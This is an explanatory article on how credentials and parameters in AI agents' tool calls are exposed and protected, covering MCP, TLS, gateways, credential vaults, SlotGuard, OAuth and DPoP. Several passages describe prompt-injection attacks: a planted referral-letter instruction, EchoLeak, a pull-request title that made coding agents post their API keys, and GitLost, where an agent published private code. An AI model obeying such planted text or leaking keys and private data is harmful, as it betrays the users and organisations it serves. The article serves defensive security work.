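# Protecting the credentials and parameters that AI agents send to external tools

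## What an agent sends when it calls a remote tool, and who can read it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and can use outside software along the way. The model itself only produces text, so to search a database or book an appointment, it writes a structured request, known as a *tool call*, that names a function and the data to run it on. Ordinary software sends this request to a tool, which does the work and returns a result. The definition of an agent in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) also includes a lasting memory, cooperation with other agents, and little or no human intervention between steps. That last feature affects privacy because an agent may make dozens of calls that nobody reads, whereas someone who fills in a web form sees what they enter and which site it goes to.

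Many tools run on other people's computers, and a call to one of them usually carries two kinds of sensitive data. The first is a *credential*, a secret that proves the right to use the service, such as a password, an access token or an API key (a long random string that a service gives a customer's software). The second is the *parameters*, the data for the task, such as a name, a location or an image. Both travel in the same message, but the tool uses them differently, so they need different kinds of protection.

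The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard that defines how an agent finds and calls the tools a server offers. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys had identified more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP servers by May 2026. In July 2026, the MCP project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

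### One call from a clinic

Suppose a doctor uploads a photograph of a mole and asks an agent whether it looks dangerous. The agent can use a skin-image classifier that another company runs on rented cloud servers. The clinic has an account there, and the agent's software holds an access token for it. The call looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: skin-tool.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
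MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: classify_lesion

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "classify_lesion",
    "arguments": {
      "patient_number": "48213",
      "image": "iVBORw0KGgo..."
    }
  }
}
```

The layout follows the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) but leaves out a few required bookkeeping fields. Each call is one HTTP request, the same kind of message a browser sends to a website. The lines at the top are headers, which contain instructions for handling the message. The part in braces is the body, written in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. The body also contains the image, as a long string of letters and digits. This string is in Base64, a standard way of writing binary data as text, and anyone can turn it back into the photograph without a key.

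The token sits in the `Authorization` header, apart from the parameters. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client (the part of the agent software that communicates over MCP) to put the token there in every request and never in the web address. The word "Bearer" names the type of token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's technical standards body, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A copy of the clinic's token therefore works as well as the original until it expires or the issuer cancels it.

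Some calls carry no token, because MCP makes authorization optional. Of the 414 internet-facing servers that Padilla tested in July 2026, 91.8% had no OAuth, the standard system for issuing such tokens. Some of those without it may use another kind of credential or be public on purpose. If a server doesn't check credentials, the example call would have no `Authorization` line but would still include the patient number and image.

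### What TLS hides, and from whom

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the encryption behind the "https" in a web address. Before sending the request, the agent's software checks a certificate that shows it has reached the right server. The two machines then agree on temporary keys, and the sender encrypts the whole HTTP message, including the headers and body. An eavesdropper on the clinic's Wi-Fi or at its internet provider can see which server the clinic contacts and roughly how much data it sends, but not the token, the patient number or the image.

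The receiving server must decrypt the message to act on it, so TLS protects the link between two machines but hides nothing from the receiving server. This matters mainly because a call often passes through other machines between the clinic's software and the classifier, and each one that decrypts the message can read all of it.

### From the model to the tool

The call begins in the model's context, which is the text and images the model has when it decides what to do next. The context includes the photograph and the patient number because the doctor supplied them. If the clinic rents its model from an AI company, the context goes to that company's servers over a separate TLS connection. That connection ends at the servers, so the company can read both parameters before the classifier receives anything. The token doesn't need to be in the context, because the model only has to pick a tool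 and supply the arguments. The client then sends the request, in the sequence described in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). A token does enter the context if someone pastes it into the conversation or the agent opens a file that contains it. From then on, the model provider can read it and the model can repeat it.

The context is also open to *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read so that the agent follows them. A language model receives its instructions and its reading matter as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes how the planted text may sit in a document, an email or the output of another tool. In the clinic's case, an attacker could add a line to a referral letter telling the agent to send every image to a second "classifier"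 that the attacker runs. TLS would not prevent this, because the attacker's server would be the legitimate endpoint of the encrypted connection. Such attacks have worked on commercial products. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

Next, the agent software, which is the program around the model, reads the model's output, recognises a tool call, builds the JSON and attaches the token. Gaire and colleagues stress that the model never connects to a tool directly, only through this program. The program is the first place where the token and the parameters are necessarily together. Whoever controls the machine it runs on can read both, whether that is the clinic's own administrator, an intruder with the same access or, for an agent in the cloud, the cloud company.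 It is also the last place where a person at the clinic can easily stop the call. The Model Context Protocol advises developers to show users the inputs of a call before sending it, to guard against malicious or accidental leaks. That can work for one photograph, but it is a weaker safeguard for an agent that makes a call every few seconds, because people who see the same prompt all day tend to click through it.

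A *gateway*, which is a server or another agent that relays tool calls, may sit between the clinic and the tool. Organisations use gateways to control which tools their agents may reach, to keep records and to limit spending. A relay that only forwards encrypted bytes has access to very little information, but it cannot do those jobs. To identify which tool a call is for, the gateway has to end the TLS connection, read the message and open a new encrypted connection onward. During that step it holds the token, the patient number and the image unencrypted, and anyone who can get into the gateway or its logs can read them.

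The July 2026 revision of MCP lets a gateway route a call without reading its body. Before it, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, a load balancer (a server that spreads requests over several machines) had to end TLS and read through the entire JSON body to find out where a call should go. Clients now copy the method and the tool name into headers, which are the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` lines in the example. The gateway can still read the body, because TLS encrypts the headers too and the gateway has to decrypt the message to read them.

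A tool's developer may also mark individual parameters for copying into headers, and software that follows the standard must then copy them. If the classifier's developer marked `patient_number` in this way, the number would appear in any system that records headers, even one set up to ignore bodies. The Model Context Protocol proposal tells developers not to mark personal data or credentials, and points out that Base64 does not keep data confidential. The tool's developer still makes the decision, not the clinic whose patient it affects.

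After the gateway, the call reaches the cloud host, the company whose computers run the tool. Padilla notes that developers commonly put remote MCP servers on rented platforms such as Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces. On such a platform, TLS may end at a front-end server, before the message reaches the classifier's program. Jones and Hardt warned in 2012 that the token could be unprotected between the front-end and back-end servers. The IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* requires protection against eavesdropping on this link. If an operator doesn't provide this protection, anyone with access to the internal network can read both the token and the parameters.

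Even if the inner link is encrypted, the host can still read the data. Cloud customers normally rent virtual machines, and a control program called the hypervisor runs several of them on one physical computer. Forough and colleagues explain that a provider with access to the hypervisor can read what an agent has in memory as plain text, whatever protections the application has. The same is true of the machine that runs the classifier. Contracts and privacy law may forbid the provider's staff from looking, but they won't stop an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor.

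The request finally reaches the tool, which must check that the token is valid and that the issuer meant it only for this server. The tool then runs its classifier on the image. The company that operates the tool sees everything in the request and can keep it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns about tokens that a server has cached or logged, because an attacker who steals one can send requests that look legitimate. It also forbids a server to pass a token it has received on to another service, so if the classifier relies on a third company's model, the tool needs a separate credential for that company. This rule covers only the token, and the tool may still have to send the photograph to the third company for its model to process.

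The tool's answer returns along the same route, so the host, the gateway and the model provider can read it too. An answer such as "probable melanoma" is at least as sensitive as the photograph. The answer also enters the model's context, so a dishonest tool could put a prompt injection in it.

### Why a credential and a parameter need different protection

The tool needs the token only to verify that the caller may use the classifier. Any other proof that establishes this equally well would work in its place.

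The agent's software can instead sign each request with a private key that never leaves its machine, and the tool can check the signature with the matching public key. The IETF guidance includes tokens of this sort, called sender-constrained tokens, which the issuer cryptographically ties to one client. A gateway that copied such a token couldn't use it without the private key.

Another possibility is to add the credential late. *LLMs don't need your secret tokens* (2025) describes a simple version, in which local software gives the model an encrypted placeholder and swaps in the real secret just before the call to the outside service. The model can plan and carry out the whole task without having the secret in its context, but the machines that handle the call after the swap still receive the real token.

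A credential can also be replaced after a leak. Jones and Hardt recommend bearer tokens that last an hour or less, so that a stolen one soon expires, and an issuer can cancel a token and make another. The clinic cannot change its patient's face or medical history after a leak.

The image is harder to hide than a credential because the tool has to compute on it. The classifier's answer depends on the pixels, which no signature or placeholder can replace. Proving that the clinic has a photograph of a mole does not help determine whether the mole is dangerous. The usual ways of hiding a credential therefore have no direct counterpart for the image. The tool normally needs the content, so whoever runs the tool normally gets it.

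The patient number falls between the two. It is a parameter, but the classifier does not need it to judge the image; it probably just returns the number with the result so that the clinic can file it. The clinic could send a random reference instead and keep the list that links references to patients. Whether a tool needs the real value depends on how it uses that value, not on where the value sits in the message. Before applying any cryptography, it helps to check whether the tool needs the field at all. There are exceptions among credentials too. Some older services accept only a password or a fixed key, so they must receive the real secret whatever the agent's software does.

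### Letting a tool use data that its operator cannot read

Two families of technology try to avoid the problem with the image. One is *homomorphic encryption* (HE), which Li and Liu (2025) define in *Homomorphic Cryptography Protocols for Measurement Information Collection* as encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it first. The clinic would send an encrypted photograph, the classifier would produce an encrypted answer, and only the clinic would have the key to read it. MCP currently handles users' inputs and results in plaintext, according to the IETF's *Ciphertext-Based AI Inference Tool Design for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a draft proposal for adding HE to the protocol.

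A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) instead lets the tool decrypt the image, but only inside an area of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on it. This isolation is meant to prevent the operating system, the hypervisor and the people who run them from reading what is inside. A TEE may hold part of a program or an entire virtual machine.

Over a network, a server with a TEE looks the same as one without. *Remote attestation* lets the clinic's software tell the difference. The hardware signs a report stating which code is running in the TEE, and the software checks the report before sending anything sensitive. The clinic still has to decide whether to trust that code with a patient's photograph.

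Who can read the data also depends on whose machine has the TEE. In the designs that Forough and colleagues sketch, the TEE surrounds the agent, its memory and its credentials, but not outside tools. A clinic that ran its agent this way would keep its own cloud provider from reading the token and the image. The image would still leave the TEE when the agent called the classifier, and the classifier's operator could read it unless the classifier ran in a TEE of its own.

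## Keys leaked by coding agents, and a vault that keeps keys away from the model

The model doesn't need a credential in its context to choose a tool, but credentials often end up there. Coding agents are prone to this because they run commands on a developer's machine, where they can access working keys for databases and cloud accounts. In early November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 public repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub. It traced most of them to a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that saves the commands a user has approved.

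### How a key gets into an approval file

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the program writes a rule into a settings file in the project folder and runs matching commands without asking in later sessions, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). The rule is sometimes a pattern that covers a family of commands and sometimes the exact command, including any password in it.

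KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks the agent to check something in a database. The agent takes the password from the project's configuration and proposes a command that contains it. After two approvals, the file `.claude/settings.local.json` might look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test *)",
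      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=example-password psql -h db.example.com)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule is harmless, but the second contains a database login in plain text. The model wrote that command, so the password was already in its context, and the approval file now holds another copy. Such copies accumulate as people click through the prompts. KIberblick reports that in Apiiro's data, one in ten approval files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

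Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which suggests that the program around the model causes it. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code wrote the full approved command into a project file by default.

The file is supposed to stay on the developer's machine. When Claude Code first creates it in a project that uses Git, the standard system for recording versions of code, it adds the file to a list of files that Git ignores on that computer. The list isn't copied with the project, so it doesn't protect a colleague who copies the project to another machine. It also has no effect if the file is already in the project's history, because Git continues to track the file as each new approval is added to it.

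Apiiro and Anthropic disagree about who publishes the files. Apiiro infers that Claude often commits them, because in 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit (a saved set of changes) that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News that people had created and committed the public copies by hand, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). The co-author line can't settle the disagreement, because it shows that Claude took part in the commit but not who chose to include the file. Cherny also acknowledged that Claude Code had not been removing secrets, and said the team was considering a basic secret scan, but gave no date.

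ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) had already warned in February that secrets were piling up in coding agents' settings folders. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) followed in April with a report on a scan by the security company Lakera of about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Lakera found 428 approval files, 33 of which held live credentials. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that the route to publication is slightly different there, because the settings file sits inside the project directory and can go out with the package when the developer publishes it.

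### What Apiiro counted

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November and found 104,185 copies of the approval file. According to Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, a string counted as a secret if it had the known format of a provider's keys or was a password beside the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to accept it.

By this rule 1,122 of the files, or 1.1%, contained at least one secret, and together they held 1,379 different ones. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) puts another 1,160 in older versions of the file, in a settings file that teams share on purpose, and in saved transcripts of agent sessions. That brings the total to 2,539. (InfoQ's summary calls the 1,122 "secrets", but they are files.)

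IT Post's breakdown of the 1,379 includes 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. One was the owner password for a medical-records app's database. Half of the affected files had been public for at least 217 days. After a file is deleted, the old version remains in the project's history and in other people's copies, so Apiiro advises owners to replace every key the file has ever held before they clean up.

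The count has several limits:

- Apiiro didn't try any of the keys, so nobody knows how many still worked. One organisation that it notified confirmed that its key was live.
- Nothing in the data indicates whether anyone has misused them.
- The 1.1% is a share of published files. Developers who never published theirs aren't in the sample, so it says little about how often Claude Code users leak a key.
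- The rule leaves out some real secrets, such as a password for a server on a private network.

Apiiro also sells security products, which is a reason to read its framing with some care.

Automatic scanners would have missed many of these leaks. Apiiro ran two common ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Scanners look for the distinctive formats of known keys, so they can miss a password typed after `PGPASSWORD=`, which can look like any other word in a command.

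Approval files contain very few of the secrets in public code. The security company GitGuardian found 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) treats that figure as a vendor's measurement, not a census. GitGuardian's next annual report, from March 2026, reported about 29 million secrets, including 24,008 in MCP configuration files. It also found that 64% of leaked secrets were still valid after four years, so many of Apiiro's untested keys may well work.

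### Why it isn't enough to keep keys out of commands

As a simple precaution, KIberblick recommends storing the password in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives to a program, and writing only the variable's name in the command. The approval file then contains `$DB_URL` instead of the password.

The agent can still read the variable. Microsoft researchers found this problem in Claude Code Action, a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub. It removed secrets from the environment of the shell commands it ran, but its file-reading tool could open `/proc/self/environ`, where Linux lists a program's environment variables. These included the agent's Anthropic API key. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files.

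An attacker can also get a key by asking the agent for it. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan typed an instruction into the title of a pull request (a proposed change to a project). Anthropic's automated security reviewer read the title and posted its own API key as a comment. The same injection worked on agents from Google and GitHub. All of these agents could read a usable key.

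### How a credential vault handles a call

A *credential vault* is a service outside the model that stores keys and adds them to approved requests. Kenney and colleagues describe one called Corvic Security Vault, and they work for the company that makes it. Each outside service has a record in the vault, called a *connector*. The record contains the service's web address, the key, and the name of the HTTP header in which the key belongs. A call then goes as follows:

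1. The model chooses a connector from a list of identifiers. The list contains no keys.
2. The agent's code writes the request without a credential. This code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the system.
3. A trusted component outside the sandbox checks where the request is going.
4. If the destination is the connector's declared host, the component adds the key and sends the request. Requests to other hosts go out without it.

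The key never reaches the agent, so the agent can't copy it into a log, a chat or an approval file. The vault also checks the host. If the referral letter in the clinic example told the agent to send the image to an attacker's "classifier", the vault wouldn't attach the clinic's token to that request. The attacker would still get the photograph, because a vault protects only the credential, not the parameters.

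As with the encrypted placeholders in *LLMs don't need your secret tokens*, any machine that handles the request after the real key is inserted can read that key. The vault's operator also holds every user's keys, which makes the vault an attractive target. Kenney and colleagues cite the AI platform Hugging Face, which detected unauthorised access to users' stored secrets in June 2024 and advised them to replace their keys. Running the vault inside a TEE could reduce the operator's access to them.

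### Corvic's test

Kenney and colleagues tested the vault on 27 September 2026 in two experiments, each with one connector. They worked from inside the sandbox, where an agent's code would run, and wrote down the yes-or-no result they expected before running each probe.

The GitHub experiment included a *positive control*, a request that should succeed if the vault works. The code sent GitHub a request for the identity of the logged-in account. The request contained no credential or `Authorization` header when the code prepared it, but GitHub returned the account's identity, so the vault must have added the key somewhere not visible to the code.

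The *negative controls* were requests that should not carry the key. Some went to echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and the replies contained no `Authorization` header or anything shaped like a token. A request to OpenAI's API failed because it had no credential, even while the GitHub connector was attached. Kenney and colleagues needed both kinds of control because a sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing.

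Other probes searched the sandbox itself. None of its 20 environment variables resembled a secret, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed. Two addresses where cloud machines can often get login credentials didn't respond. All 16 probes that Kenney and colleagues scored had the expected security outcome.

In the other experiment, the connector to FRED, an economic database, didn't work. FRED expects the key in the web address, but the connector sent it in an `Authorization` header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored connectors separately on whether they worked and whether they were secure, so this failure isn't among the 16 results.

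The failure weakens the FRED experiment as evidence about secrecy. FRED's reply proves that the sandbox had a network connection, but the experiment doesn't prove that the vault could attach the FRED key to any request. If the vault wasn't handling the key at all, the key would be absent from the echo services whether or not the vault withholds keys from other hosts. The GitHub experiment, in which the positive control succeeded, is much better evidence that the vault sends a key to one host and withholds it from others.

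Sixteen probes of one product, run once by its makers, amount to a check that the basic mechanism works. Kenney and colleagues say much the same and list what they left out. They didn't test redirects, in which a server tells the client to repeat its request at another address, or DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the machine that a familiar web name points to. Both matter for a vault whose main rule concerns the destination. They also didn't test:

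- what happens when an attacker takes over the declared host
- the renewal of OAuth tokens
- MCP sessions
- tools that work through a browser.

Nor did they verify how the vault encrypts stored keys, separates one customer from another, controls its administrators' access or keeps its audit logs.

The design also doesn't work for every kind of key. Corvic's vault adds credentials as HTTP headers, but database programs such as `psql` don't use HTTP. More than a quarter of the 1,379 secrets in Apiiro's approval files were database passwords. To protect those, a vault would need a component that logs in to the database for the agent.

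### A proxy beside each agent

A vault can also be a small program that runs alongside the agent. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes this setup for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit had found 12 API keys in one agent's shell configuration file, including keys for GitHub and the agent's language model provider. Another agent had stored all its credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read.

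In Maiti's design, the agent runs in one container (an isolated package of software) and the keys are in another beside it, called a *sidecar*. To use an outside service, the agent sends its request to the sidecar at a local address. The sidecar adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. It also limits how many requests the agent can make, how large they are and where they go. A separate network rule stops the agent from bypassing the sidecar to contact servers that aren't on an approved list.

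An intruder who takes over the agent's container can use the sidecar but can't copy the keys and use them elsewhere. Maiti concludes that this design eliminates the kind of exposure the audit found. That follows, provided nobody puts a key back into the agent's container and the containers stay isolated from each other. The audit is good evidence that the problem was real, but it did not test the sidecar the way Corvic's probes tested the vault.

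### Giving the model a realistic stand-in

Vaults and sidecars protect keys that an administrator has registered. Keys also turn up unexpectedly, for example when an agent lists the programs running on a computer and one of them was started with a key in its command. The agent software adds that list, including the key, to the transcript (the record of the session) and sends it to the model provider.

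*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) runs on the user's side, between the agent software and the model provider, and replaces secrets before the transcript goes to the provider. It is meant to protect against an honest-but-curious provider, one that runs the model correctly but may keep what it receives. It treats the local computer, its files and its tools as trusted.

A plain label such as `API_KEY` would hide the secret too, but the model may conclude that the key is missing, or write a command that no longer works. SlotGuard uses a fake key that looks real. If $v$ is the real key, it picks the stand-in $z_v$ at random:

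$$z_v \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\mathcal{F}_{m(v)})$$

Here $m(v)$ is the format that SlotGuard keeps, such as the key's length, opening characters and alphabet, and $\mathcal{F}_{m(v)}$ is the set of all strings with that format, each equally likely to be picked. The random part of the stand-in therefore contains no information about the real key, although the format may still reveal which service the key belongs to.

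SlotGuard uses the same stand-in wherever the key appears, so the model can refer to it consistently. When the model requests a tool call that needs the key, SlotGuard replaces the stand-in with the real value on the local machine. It also replaces the private parts of file paths, because a name like `layoff_bob.pdf` can be sensitive. It usually keeps the file type, which the model needs to choose a suitable command.

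Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions, and SlotGuard leaked none of them. When SlotGuard used stand-ins without its record of how protected values reappear later in a session, 23.5% of the credentials leaked, because some were split up or embedded in longer text. The same share leaked with labelled placeholders.

They also gave four models 200 tasks to see whether the replacements interfered with the work. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

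| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original transcript | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transcript with SlotGuard's stand-ins | 93.5% | 100% | 98% | 89.5% |
| Transcript with labelled placeholders | 31.5% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 38.5% |
| Transcript with plain labels | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Plain labels made the agents almost useless. With SlotGuard, three of the four models did as well or nearly as well as before, and DeepSeek lost about ten points. The basic replacement step took a median of 14 microseconds per turn. An optional local model that looks for sensitive names took about three-quarters of a second.

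Xia and Park measured the leak rate of zero on secrets they had planted and labelled themselves. In real use, SlotGuard has to recognise a secret before it can replace it, and any secret it misses goes to the provider. Apiiro's results with ordinary scanners suggest that passwords inside commands could be hard to recognise, although SlotGuard has rules for some of these patterns.

SlotGuard covers some keys that Corvic's vault can't, because it can put a real value into a database connection or an environment variable as well as a web request. But SlotGuard restores a key when a local tool call requires it, whereas Corvic's vault checks which host will receive the key. An injected instruction might therefore cause the model to include the stand-in in a command that contacts an attacker, and SlotGuard might supply the real key. Xia and Park didn't design SlotGuard to prevent keys from being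 sent to a hostile destination.

### An agent can misuse a key it never sees

With any of these methods, the agent can still use the key, so someone who can influence the agent may not need to steal it. Computer scientists call this the confused-deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

*GitLost* (2026) describes an attack of this kind that the security group Noma Labs disclosed in July 2026. A researcher posted an ordinary-looking message on a public GitHub project. An AI agent with access to the company's private code read the message, followed its instructions and published private code in a public comment, even though the attacker never had a password.

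Corvic's vault would probably not have stopped this, because the agent reads private code and posts public comments through the same host, and the vault's host check approves both. Maiti's list of permitted destinations has a similar gap, because it lets some agents contact the messaging services Slack and Telegram, where an attacker can also open an account. Blocking unknown hosts prevents the simplest thefts, but an attacker may also be able to use a permitted host.

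Sometimes agents leak data without an attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports that coding agents used by developers at more than 300 organisations published over 13,000 internal images on GitHub, where anyone could see them. The agents were attaching screenshots to proposed changes, as developers often ask them to. They were allowed to upload files, so hiding the key from the model would not have prevented the leak.

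Kenney and colleagues include this limit in their assessment of the vault. They rated the likelihood and impact of eight threats from one to five, then multiplied the two ratings to score each threat. The ratings are based on the team's judgment of its own product rather than on measurements.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---:|---:|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
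| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Key found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with more access than it needs | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The highest remaining score is for a connector with too much access. If a key allows its holder to delete a database, the agent can delete the database through the vault. The drop from 25 to 12 for prompt injection has the least evidence, because none of the probes tried to trick an agent. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next experiment would be to run an established set of injection attacks against an agent with a vault.

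The remaining defences limit what the agent can do with its access. They include issuing tokens with narrower permissions, having ordinary software outside the model check each action against fixed rules, and requiring a person's approval for transfers, deletions and publication. GitHub cancels its Copilot coding agent's token when the session ends, and lets the agent propose changes but not write them directly into a project's main version. GitHub also aims to have a person involved before any change that can't be undone. To stop an attack like GitLost, that requirement would have to cover public comments, since someone may copy the private code from a comment before anyone deletes the comment.

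## The Model Context Protocol's access tokens

An agent can misuse a credential it never sees, so the credential's permissions matter. A password often gives access to a whole account, but the issuer of an access token can limit the token to a few actions, on one server, for a short time.

MCP had no authorization rules when Anthropic launched it. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists what each revision since has added: OAuth in March 2025, tokens meant for one named server that June, a new way for clients to identify themselves that November, and further checks on 28 July 2026. Authorization is still optional, but remote servers that use it should follow the procedure below.

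### How the clinic gets its token

In the clinic example, the agent's software is the client and the classifier is the server it wants to use. A separate *authorization server* logs the doctor in and issues tokens. The classifier's company may run it, or may leave the job to an identity provider. Under the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, the first call goes as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The classifier refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorization server. It should also list the *scopes* (permissions) that the call needs, such as `images:classify`.
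2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. In the preferred method, its identifier is a web address where the authorization server can fetch a description of the client.
3. The client picks a random secret $v$ and computes $c = \mathrm{SHA256}(v)$, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out $v$. It then opens the authorization server's login page in the doctor's browser and passes along $c$, the scopes and the classifier's address.
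4. The doctor logs in and approves the request. The browser returns to the client with a one-time *authorization code*.
5. The client sends the code and $v$ to the authorization server, which checks that $v$ has the fingerprint $c$. It then returns an access token. It may add a *refresh token*, which the client can later exchange for a new access token without another login.
6. The client repeats the call with the access token.

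The secret $v$ is part of a method called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the code in step 4 can't exchange it for an access token without $v$. MCP clients must use PKCE, and must stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it.

The token itself is often a short signed record. The clinic's might decode to this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.skin-tool.example",
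  "sub": "clinic-117",
  "aud": "https://skin-tool.example/mcp",
  "scope": "images:classify",
  "exp": 1796470200
}
```

The fields are the issuer, the account, the *audience*, the scope and the expiry time (in seconds since the start of 1970). The audience is the server the token is for, which the client named in step 3. The classifier must reject a token with any other audience, even if the signature is genuine and the token hasn't expired.

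The Model Context Protocol requires the audience check, although the check depends on an authorization server that can issue tokens for a particular audience. The protocol only recommends short lifetimes and narrow scopes, and it sets no maximum lifetime.

Scopes can also widen during a task. If the agent tries to delete an old image with the token above, the classifier should refuse and list the missing permission. The client can then ask the doctor for a token with the old scopes and the new one. This saves the doctor from approving the same things again, but the token's permissions tend to accumulate over a long task.

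The procedure is designed for a person sitting at a browser, but many agents now run in the cloud while their user is away. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's roadmap, updated on 16 November, existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens instead.

### Why the classifier must not pass the token on

Suppose the classifier sends its images to a third company's vision model. The developer's easiest option is to forward the clinic's token with each image, but that would create two problems.

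One risk is that the vision company could use the token to act as the clinic. It is a bearer token with the classifier as its audience, so the vision company, or anyone who found the token in the company's logs, could send it to the classifier and be treated as the clinic.

The other problem is that the vision company would have to accept a token meant for a different server. Suppose the clinic also has a token for an appointment-booking tool. If the vision company doesn't check audiences, the booking tool's operator could pose as the clinic by presenting that token to the vision company.

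MCP bans token forwarding because of these problems. The classifier instead acts as a client of the vision company's authorization server, which issues it a separate token. The vision company never receives the clinic's token, which works only at the classifier even if someone steals it.

Developers sometimes make mistakes when checking access tokens. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes servers that forward tokens without verifying them and others that reject requests because the token's audience doesn't match. The second mistake is safer, but a developer may respond by turning off the audience check.

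A server that connects the client to another company's service can also let an attacker bypass consent. The server may use one fixed identity with the other company, which may remember that the doctor approved that identity and not ask again. An attacker who registers a new client with the server could then gain access without the doctor's agreement. MCP requires such servers to ask for consent separately for each newly registered client.

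### Tying a token to a private key

Restricting a token's audience stops it from working at other servers, but a thief can still use it at the intended one. A sender-constrained token is meant to prevent that. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines one way to make such tokens, called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession).

When the client asks for a token, it signs the request with a private key that it never sends and includes the matching public key. The authorization server ties the token to that public key. From then on, each call needs a fresh signed statement, called a *proof*, as well as the token. For the clinic's call, the proof might contain:

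```json
{
  "jti": "5f0c2e9a-...",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://skin-tool.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1796468400,
  "ath": "..."
}
```

The proof's fields are a unique identifier, the request method, the address, the time and a hash of the access token, and its header contains the public key. The classifier checks the signature and confirms that the key is the one tied to the token. It then compares the method, the address and the token hash with the request it received, and rejects a proof that is too old. It can also keep a list of identifiers to catch repeats, or give the client a *nonce*, an unpredictable value that the next proof must include.

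The table shows what a thief could do with each kind of token.

| What the thief has | With a bearer token | With a DPoP token |
|---|---|---|
| The token alone | Make any call it allows until it expires | Nothing |
| A full copy of one request | The same | Reuse the proof for a short time, if the server doesn't catch repeats |
| The token and the client's private key | The same | Make any call it allows until it expires |
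| Control of the client program | The same | Make calls through the client, and prepare proofs for later if the server doesn't require nonces |

DPoP is most useful when a token leaks through a log, a server's memory or a published file. The client must keep the private key somewhere safer, because anyone who copies a file containing both can use the token. Some devices have protected storage that lets a program sign with a key but not read it.

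A copied request would be a bigger problem in MCP than in many other systems. The proof covers the method and the address but not the body, and MCP tool calls to one server are normally all `POST` requests to the same address. A proof made for `classify_lesion` would therefore also match a call to a different tool or about a different patient. A dishonest gateway could even change the body of the original request. Fett and colleagues rely on TLS to prevent such changes, but TLS ends at the gateway. They do allow extensions that add more of the request to the proof.

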